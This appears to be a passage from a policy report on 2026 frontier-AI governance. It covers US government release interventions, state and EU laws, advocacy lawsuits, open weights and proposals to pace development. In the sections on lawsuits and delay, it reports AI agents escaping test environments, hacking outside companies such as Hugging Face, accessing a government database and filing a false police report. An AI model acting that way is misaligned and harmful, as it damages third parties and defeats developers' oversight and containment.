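The view extends beyond the administration's political opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favors lighter regulation, describes the June order as a system of involuntary approval.

| Government action in 2026 | Legal basis | Could the developer refuse? |
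|---|---|---|
| Review for up to 30 days (June 2) | The president's authority over federal agencies | Yes |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 12) | Export-control law, on a disputed reading | No, unless a court stepped in |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 (June 26) | None, because it was a request | Yes on paper |
| Unpublished testing framework (August) | The June 2 order | Yes on paper |

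The administration says that the order bars mandatory licensing and that companies choose when to release. This is correct as a description of the law, but companies may still feel pressure to comply with a voluntary request, especially if the government has recently penalized another developer.

The best test of Conner's argument would be a developer releasing a model after officials asked it to wait. If the developer faced no consequences, the argument would look much weaker. OpenAI also had reasons other than fear to agree. The delay was short, and a good relationship with officials could help it win government contracts.

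A normal licensing system gives applicants protections such as published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. The US arrangement gives developers none of these in a form they can enforce. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action against Fable "the worst version" of licensing because it came after release and followed no agreed threshold. Anthropic made a similar complaint in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but supported stronger government power, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set by statute.

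Congress could build such a process on what the agencies have already made. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the June order provides the hardest part of a mandatory system, an official test of when a model becomes dangerous, but attaches no obligation to that test.

### The government as a customer

When this began, the Pentagon was already disputing Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, but he did not rule out autonomous weapons forever.

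Defense officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply its models without the limits. Alternatively, they said they might label the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one treated the company as a danger and the other treated its models as essential. The Pentagon eventually chose the supply-chain risk designation.

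Conner notes that a day after the confrontation, OpenAI signed an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI said the agreement reflected the same two limits, although it accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" that Anthropic had rejected. A customer with several suppliers can punish one company for restricting the use of its models and still get AI from another. This resembles the two-developer game, where a developer that holds back alone loses most of the prize.

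Anthropic kept its limits and sued. It had to go to two courts because the Pentagon had used two supply-chain laws, and challenges under one of them go directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. This helps explain why the company largely won in one court and lost in the other.

The dispute did not change a release date, but it affects safety investment because a developer that writes down what its model must never do now has to consider that a government may treat the document as a hostile act. The courts have reduced that risk but not removed it. Developers with large federal contracts, or with plans to sell shares, have the most reason to keep such limits vague.

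In the spring of 2026, while the government was defending its decision to call Anthropic a security risk, other officials were consulting the company on how to test dangerous models. Anthropic says it spent ten weeks advising several agencies, including the Treasury and Commerce departments, on the approach behind the June order.

### What the law requires before a release

American states have gone further than Congress in setting public rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed at frontier models, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessment of catastrophic risks and any role outside evaluators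 played in it.

Google's three-week delay in publishing a safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably be illegal now under SB 53. The law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but Google would have struggled to claim that exemption for an "experimental" model already open to free users.

SB 53 does not require any specific test or let the state block a release. A developer could publish a report describing serious risks and release the model the same day, provided it had followed its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than two hours' profit for the developer in the earlier invented example, which loses $90 million in profit with each week of delay.

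A legal duty to follow a published framework makes a company's promises more credible, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. A developer can weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's legislature originally passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's. The amended version takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California.

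The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these Western laws that requires developers to test their models. Any developer that offers a very powerful general-purpose model in the EU must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026 with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. At its latest quarterly rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, which would make its maximum fine about $2 billion.

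A code of practice explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time of release, and to go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused. The developer decides what is acceptable and does not need the AI Office's approval, but the European Commission can later require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

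In 2026 the EU postponed parts of its AI Act. Rules for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products will now apply from August 2028. The postponement did not change the duties on general-purpose models.

Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had to negotiate with Anthropic for access to Mythos. They reached an agreement by June 1, almost two months after the company announced the model, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

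Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with developers and has no legal power to demand access or delay a launch. In the weeks before the Fable launch, its staff were among the testers who spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards.

China comes closest to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Under the accompanying technical standard, at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Many of the prohibited subjects are political, so the assessment does little to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. The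 rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

| Jurisdiction | Publication | Testing | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Safety framework and a report on each new model | Developer chooses its tests and summarizes the results | None |
| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | None |
| European Union (AI Act) | Summary of training data; most safety documents go only to regulators | Mandatory for the most powerful models | Can restrict or recall a model, but no advance approval |
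| United Kingdom | No special duty for frontier models | Voluntary, by a government institute | None |
| China | Registration with the authorities | Mandatory for public services, mostly on content | Yes, before launch |

### When does official involvement make a model safer?

Governments can help most when they know something the developer does not. The NSA has classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work and which American systems are weakest, so its experts may recognize a dangerous ability that a company's own testers would dismiss. They also would not lose sales by reporting it. Anthropic has promised officials early access to its models and safeguards, along with technical staff and computing power for their tests. If those tests find faults before release, they will do more good than an order to withdraw a model that customers already depend on.

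Official delays could also ease the race between developers if they applied to every developer equally. In June they nearly did, though more by accident than design. Fable was unavailable for almost three weeks and OpenAI had to postpone its general release by thirteen days, so neither company gained much time on the other. If officials had stopped only one of them, the other would have gained a first-mover advantage. Conner worries that a president could do this deliberately, for example by holding back a company he disliked while approving a rival in which his family had invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a secret process would make it hard to detect.

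Unpredictable intervention can also discourage people from reporting problems. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its model's safeguards. Reporting the flaw to the government and repairing it would cost $5 million and prevent $20 million in expected losses to the company, a net gain of $15 million. But if there is a 10% chance that officials respond by shutting the model down for three weeks, at a cost of $90 million a week, the expected loss from a shutdown is $27 million, and reporting leaves the developer $12 million worse off. It would keep quiet whenever it thought the chance of a shutdown was above about 5.6%, and a $1 million fine for silence would hardly affect the decision.

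A clear rule could restore developers' incentive to report flaws without making officials more lenient. Officials could promise that a developer that reports a flaw within a day can keep its model online during repairs, unless the flaw meets a published definition of severe danger. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are drafting a scale that could provide that definition. It rates a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how hard it is to discover. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would have scored low on added ability because weaker models could do the same things.

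Developers have so far continued to disclose incidents. In July, only weeks after the government had shown how abruptly it could act, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies. Anthropic also disclosed incidents that summer. Some of these incidents had outside victims, however, so they would have been hard to hide. Flaws that only the developer knows about are a better test of whether companies will disclose problems, but outsiders cannot count the ones that companies keep to themselves.

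The arrangements made since June may give officials more information and the public less. Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of serious jailbreaks and to share its reports on attackers with the government before publishing them. If CAISI no longer publishes its findings on leading models, outside researchers cannot check whether officials asked for the right fixes, and smaller developers cannot learn from the mistakes of larger ones.

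## What do advocacy groups demand, and what have they changed?

Advocacy groups cannot hold back a model themselves, so they try to influence the people who can, through petitions, elections, new laws and lawsuits. Their demands differ widely in how they would affect safety work and release dates.

| Demand | Harm its supporters put first | Likely effect on safety investment | Likely effect on release dates |
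|---|---|---|---|
| Halt or slow frontier development | Extinction or loss of control | Rises if developers must prove safety before resuming | Later for the strongest models |
| Protect children and consumers | Self-harm, manipulation, false advertising | Rises for filters, age checks and monitoring | Small |
| Protect civil rights and jobs | Discrimination, surveillance, unemployment | Rises mainly at the organizations that use AI | Almost none |
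| Keep open models legal | Power concentrated in a few companies | Moves some testing to outsiders | Earlier for open models |
| Build faster with few rules | Lost cures and growth, a Chinese lead | Left to each developer | Earlier |

In the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, signatories asked developers to pause for six months and use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if developers did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no developer announced a pause. OpenAI's rivals took about a year to release models that beat GPT-4 on most standard tests, but they were struggling to catch up, and there is no sign that the letter slowed any of them down. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, announced a new AI company less than four months later.

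In October 2025 the institute organized a statement whose signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The ban would not affect today's products. A company could wait out a six-month pause, but under the ban it would have to convince outside scientists with evidence before building superintelligence.

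The protest group Stop the AI Race wants AI companies to commit to a conditional pause, which they could do without any new law. In March 2026, dozens of its supporters went to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and asked the chief executives to pledge publicly that they would pause if the other companies did (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Such promises might be enough if each company prefers to pause when the others do (an assurance game), but not if each would do better by continuing while the others pause (a prisoner's dilemma).

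Campaigners who want a slowdown disagree about how bluntly to ask for one. The employees' petition asked only for the tools to slow AI later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks it went about as far as it could without losing important signatures. He also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who complained that the petition was "softpedaling". Soares wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

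Child-safety groups mostly want changes that a developer can make to a product already on sale, such as parental controls and better responses to talk of suicide. These changes take money and staff time but rarely delay a frontier model. They also have opponents. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) reports fears across the political spectrum that age checks could lead to censorship.

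Civil-rights groups and unions often focus on whoever uses the AI. In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required employers to provide human reviewers without requiring developers to test their models for longer.

### Open models: more inspectors, no recall

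On July 24, 2026, six weeks after the government forced Fable 5 offline, 25 companies published an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. They included Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir (Fortune, 2026). By August 3, the letter had more than 270 signatories. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads it as an attempt to prevent a ban and considers fear of a ban reasonable after what happened to Fable.

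Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that open models can be safer than closed ones because many researchers can examine them, find faults and develop safeguards, while a closed model may fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. It adds that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse.

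Whether the extra scrutiny is worth the loss of control depends partly on whether the model's users want its faults repaired. Suppose a fault does $1 million of harm a day, and outside researchers find it in an open model after 10 days. The developer of a closed model takes 40 days to find the same fault, then repairs it for everyone, so the fault does $40 million of harm in the closed model.

The open model has done $10 million of harm when its developer publishes a repaired version. If the fault is bad medical advice, most users will switch, and perhaps 5% of the harm will continue. The open model would then take another 600 days to do as much harm as the closed one. If the fault is that the model helps people plan cyberattacks, the attackers will keep the old version. With 95% of the harm continuing, the open model will have done more harm than the closed one within 32 days of the repair.

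A developer that hosts its own model can give it to a few partners first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but one that publishes weights has to find the serious faults beforehand. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed an open-weight model to run more safety tests, and Altman explained that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. Before releasing the model in August, OpenAI also trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate what a criminal could do with it. In this case, OpenAI did more safety work and released the model later because it could not undo the release.

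The companies on both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model. According to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, the three biggest companies missing at the launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had the most to gain from a crackdown. That explanation for their absence looks weaker now, because OpenAI and Google later signed. Anthropic did not sign, and according to Willison, it replied that it had never advocated a ban, but it warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks and wanted action against large-scale distillation.

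OpenAI also endorsed the employees' petition for a way to slow frontier AI development. Its two positions are consistent only if that method would also slow developers that publish their models' weights.

### Do present harms and catastrophes compete?

Within days of the 2023 letter, Timnit Gebru and three other researchers known for their work on the harms of language models published a reply. They objected that the letter's signatories worried about hypothetical dangers and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. If fear of catastrophe does distract from present harms, then one group's success partly undermines another's work.

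Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments measured individuals' concerns, though, and a small organization may not have the staff to campaign on both issues.

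There is some evidence of competition for staff. Four nonprofits that sued the leading developers in November 2026 say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of advanced models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Their statement is weak evidence of how much other work they gave up, because they have a legal reason to emphasize the diversion. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can sue under the state's unfair competition law if it diverted resources to respond to the practice it is challenging.

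In August 2025, 44 state attorneys general warned a dozen AI companies about sexually inappropriate conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). A year later, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led 15 states in demanding answers from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). In the letter, Bird complained that OpenAI had never confirmed that its supposedly isolated test environment was isolated (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

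Alabama, part of that coalition, followed with a subpoena. In October, eight states sued OpenAI, and their lawsuits covered both harm to teenagers and rogue agents. Officials who had organized around child safety were using consumer-protection law against rogue agents, a danger that catastrophic-risk groups had been warning about.

The number of states fell from 44 to 15 to 8, perhaps because the alliance weakens as it turns to less familiar dangers. The drop could equally be because a lawsuit takes far more work than a letter.

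Legislatures can also deal with both subjects. In autumn 2025, Newsom signed SB 53 and, two weeks later, a law requiring safeguards in companion chatbots, especially for children.

### What survived in the state laws

California's SB 1047 would have gone much further than SB 53. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024 with support from advocacy groups including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the youth-led group Encode. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

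OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and Wiener made several of them in August. He dropped a proposed state agency and criminal penalties for lying to it. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance", and it let the attorney general sue over careless practices only after they had caused harm or an imminent threat.

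Supporters of open models also won concessions. Developers no longer had to shut down copies of a model outside their control, and anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying someone else's model was exempt. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53. Wiener had based the new bill on recommendations from an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto, and Anthropic endorsed it. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, and late amendments removed a requirement for outside audits.

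In negotiations over New York's RAISE Act, Governor Hochul got the bill's own ban on such releases removed and its maximum fines cut from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

In both states, advocates won disclosure requirements but lost the clause most likely to delay a release. Industry lobbying probably contributed to that loss, but a governor may worry about driving away large employers even without being lobbied. The laws that passed still require some safety work, because a developer that must follow its published framework needs staff to apply it.

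Consumer groups are suspicious when AI developers ask for help with AI's dangers. Public Citizen, a consumer-rights organization, accuses the companies of first fighting "tooth and nail against meaningful regulation." In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise opposes letting the industry design its own oversight.

### The fight over who may regulate

Opponents of state rules have also tried to take away states' power to make them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected, as did many child-safety groups. Senator Marsha Blackburn briefly agreed to a compromise but withdrew her support because she thought it would leave children and musicians unprotected. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

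Without that vote, California might not have been able to enforce SB 53. Concern for children helped protect a law about catastrophic risk, a largely separate issue.

A second attempt, through a defense bill, failed in December 2025. Trump then signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered excessive. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would override many state laws but spare those on child safety. That exemption could split the alliance by giving child-safety groups less reason to defend SB 53.

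Both sides of the debate over AI regulation are spending heavily on elections through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited amounts if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favor light national rules. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state races. Two former members of Congress founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards, and it aimed to raise $50 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm in February 2026.

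At the start of the election year, the industry's committees had almost four times as much money as Public First hoped to raise. Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Even if attacks like this do not defeat a candidate, other legislators learn from them that sponsoring a similar bill could make them targets too.

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and Swenson reports that they are stressing the need to regulate AI. Leading the Future had supported candidates from both parties, so the overall result is weak evidence of whether its spending worked.

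### Suing to stop, and suing over a slowdown

Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the four nonprofits that sued in November want a court order barring Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from further developing their most advanced models. This demand goes further than any law a state legislature had passed. The nonprofits are Public Citizen; Heat Initiative, a child-safety group; the Alliance for Secure AI; and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

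The nonprofits suing four AI developers rely on California's law against unfair business practices and allege a public nuisance, meaning harm to the health or comfort of the community. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the nonprofits call unlawful. Two concern future systems: AI that improves itself, and AI that matches or surpasses people generally. The other three concern deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

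The plaintiffs argue that recent incidents show the danger has already begun. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that AI agents gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database and submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. A judge could accept all of this and still doubt that a state court should halt a whole industry's research. As of November 13, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

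A lawsuit could produce useful evidence even if it fails to stop development. If the case survives early attempts to dismiss it, the nonprofits could demand internal test schedules and messages about rivals' launches. These could show whether competition shortened a particular test, which no public record has yet shown.

But the case could also make companies less candid. The plaintiffs quote Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly", and the warning about insurance in Anthropic's filing for its share sale. Florida's attorney general accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. Company lawyers may advise executives to warn less and staff to put fewer concerns in writing.

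Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the developers in September because they think the companies agreed to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They filed the case under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. They say the coordination mostly happened on September 12, when Amodei published his call for slower development and the heads of the other three companies publicly agreed. They argue that a joint slowdown would leave customers with less for their money.

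The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Still, a developer now faces one lawsuit for continuing and another for allegedly agreeing with its rivals to slow down.

### The states against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On September 28, the state asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). The request was still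 pending in mid-November.

After Florida made this request, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request almost certainly did not cause the pause, since Fortune had reported two days earlier that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment.

Republican attorneys general brought most of the October lawsuits, although the Trump administration has generally favored faster development. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they represent seven of the eight states: Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eighth is Arizona. The states allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, reinforces delusions and encourages some users to harm themselves or others.

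The eight U.S. states suing OpenAI want civil penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that these are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)). There is no accepted test for that, so a judge who required proof would be banning the work indefinitely. If the judge accepted OpenAI's own tests instead, the restriction might change very little.

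The states have also sued only OpenAI, and an order delaying its models would give its rivals a first-mover advantage. The nonprofits' suit avoids part of this problem by naming five leading American developers, though Chinese companies could still release their models.

A company under this kind of pressure has a reason to want its rivals held to the same requirements. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over teenagers' addiction to social media and promised new safety measures. It quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI has responded to the states by calling for industry-wide policies.

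Private lawsuits provide the best evidence that legal pressure can change a product. Tech Justice Law's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes the case the group brought in 2024 against the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google on behalf of Megan Garcia, whose teenage son had died by suicide. About a year later, with more families suing and officials investigating, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of another teenager sued OpenAI over his death, and within about a week the company said it would add parental controls.

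The timing suggests that the lawsuits probably had some influence, though both companies might eventually have acted without them. The changes applied to young users of existing products and did not delay a frontier model. They may also be less effective than they appear. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune reports that the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of its protections did not work as intended.

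So many cases could also divide a company's safety work. Eight states are suing OpenAI in eight separate courts, and Florida and dozens of private plaintiffs are suing it too. Different judges could order different protections for the same product, and the engineers who build filters may spend weeks explaining them to lawyers. A single national standard would avoid that duplication, but the families who sued in 2024 and 2025 would have had to wait for Congress to pass one.

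### What does delay cost?

People who want faster development object that campaigners count the harm a model might do but not the good. Marc Andreessen, whose firm helps fund Leading the Future, wrote in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

About five million people die worldwide each month. Suppose that delaying AI research by a month also delayed medical advances that would have prevented 1% of those deaths. Because of the delay, 50,000 more people would die. If the extra safety work was meant to prevent a disaster that would kill a million people, it would have to reduce the probability of that disaster by five percentage points to offset those deaths. If the disaster would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of a thousandth of a percentage point would be more than enough.

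So people who fear different disasters can agree on the medical benefits but disagree about a month's delay. The calculation also assumes that developers' work during that month makes the disaster less likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes a more careful case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone now alive will die without it. Counting only the interests of existing people, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting if success would greatly lengthen their lives. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. This supports longer tests between training and release and argues against a long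 ban on training.

Delaying a single release usually does less harm than delaying the whole field, because older models stay on sale and users lose only the improvement. If a new model would have produced an idea for a drug a month sooner, the drug would still need years of clinical trials, so the earlier idea would help only if the rest of the process could start sooner too.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but think that changes in people and organizations will do more to determine how quickly its effects appear. If they are right, a hospital that needs three years to reorganize its work loses little when a model is released six weeks late. But the delay would also give the hospital little extra time to prepare for the model's dangers.

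Kapoor and his coauthors want institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Advocates who agreed might focus less on release dates and more on helping hospitals, utilities and local governments repair their software and plan for failures. This approach would not depend on developers' restraint and would help against open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. But it would take years. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test, before any release that an advocacy group could have tried to delay.

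## Could a common rule slow every developer at once?

A common rule lets a developer slow down without falling behind its rivals, because they must slow down too. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help make such a rule possible. *Pacing the Frontier* lists 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

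They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they did not commit their own employers to anything. They also did not specify a speed limit, the level of capability at which a slowdown should start, or who should decide when it ends.

People at rival companies found it easier to sign such a modest request, but they disagreed about what should come next. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing works only if countries do it together, and could make things worse if done badly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

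### Amodei's plan

In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which countries and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Every frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its commitments.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
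- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He gave two reasons for acting now. AI's growing role in building its own successors had greatly sped up progress since about the summer, and the hack of Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of badly aligned agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent the time on alignment.

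According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the plan, Demis Hassabis endorsed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

In November, Amodei followed with five principles for a federal law.

| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
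| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or outside organizations they license, test frontier models |
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier developer gives them roughly an employee's access |
| Speed limit | Developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve future ones |
| Pacing | Developers may not train or deploy models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match |

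He also wants the government to be able to block any release, training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, through a well-defined process that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he still prefers this to letting companies weigh the risks of their own work.

Congress may be more receptive once Democrats take control in January, but Stanton (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the White House may respond coolly.

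### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei suggests an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the speed limit, which a qualified agency could lengthen. Anthropic's own trial lasts only 14 days per model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time.

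The theory of races between developers would predict this gap, because a developer that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law would delay them all by the same number of days.

The research time a developer loses by waiting depends on how much the new model speeds up its research. If the model makes its researchers 20% faster, they lose 10 days in a 60-day wait, because with the model they could have done the same work in 50 days. In a 14-day wait they lose a little over two days. If the model doubled their speed, they would lose 30 days in the 60-day wait.

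A waiting period therefore has the most effect when AI is accelerating its own development fastest. People who doubt that this acceleration will happen have less reason to object to the rule, since they would expect it to change little.

Lifland projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These delays are roughly four or five times as long as those he expects from a lasting 14-day wait. His estimates assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid the wait by releasing its progress to its own researchers in small steps.

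This kind of speed limit would not necessarily delay releases, because a developer could sell a new model to the public while its own researchers waited to use it. Users might then find faults before the model helped build its successor. But the developer would also have more reason to rush the model to market, since it could not yet use it for research. Longer testing before release would require a separate rule.

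### Four ways to limit speed

Shortly after the employees published their letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four kinds of limit the government could impose on American developers.

| Limit | Example | What auditors would check | How a developer might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power goes to serving outside customers | Whether the work really is for customers | Stockpile AI-generated training data for later |
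| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | How the developer uses its chips, and whether it publishes the results | Have another company generate training data and send it back |
| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Whether a model's activity counts as AI research | Disguise AI research as other work |
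| Maximum risk | No more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | Independent assessors' estimates of the danger | Press the assessors for lower estimates |

The group describes the pause as a stopgap while officials prepare something better. During the pause, engineers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

Minimum shares for other uses would leave a developer 5% of its computing power for capability research. The group would also bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, to stop them from getting around the limit through their customers.

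Safety research raises a harder problem, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable, and the company knows more about the experiment than a regulator does. The group proposes making the company publish the work. A developer that used its safety allowance for capability research would then pay for all the computing power but have to share the results with every competitor.

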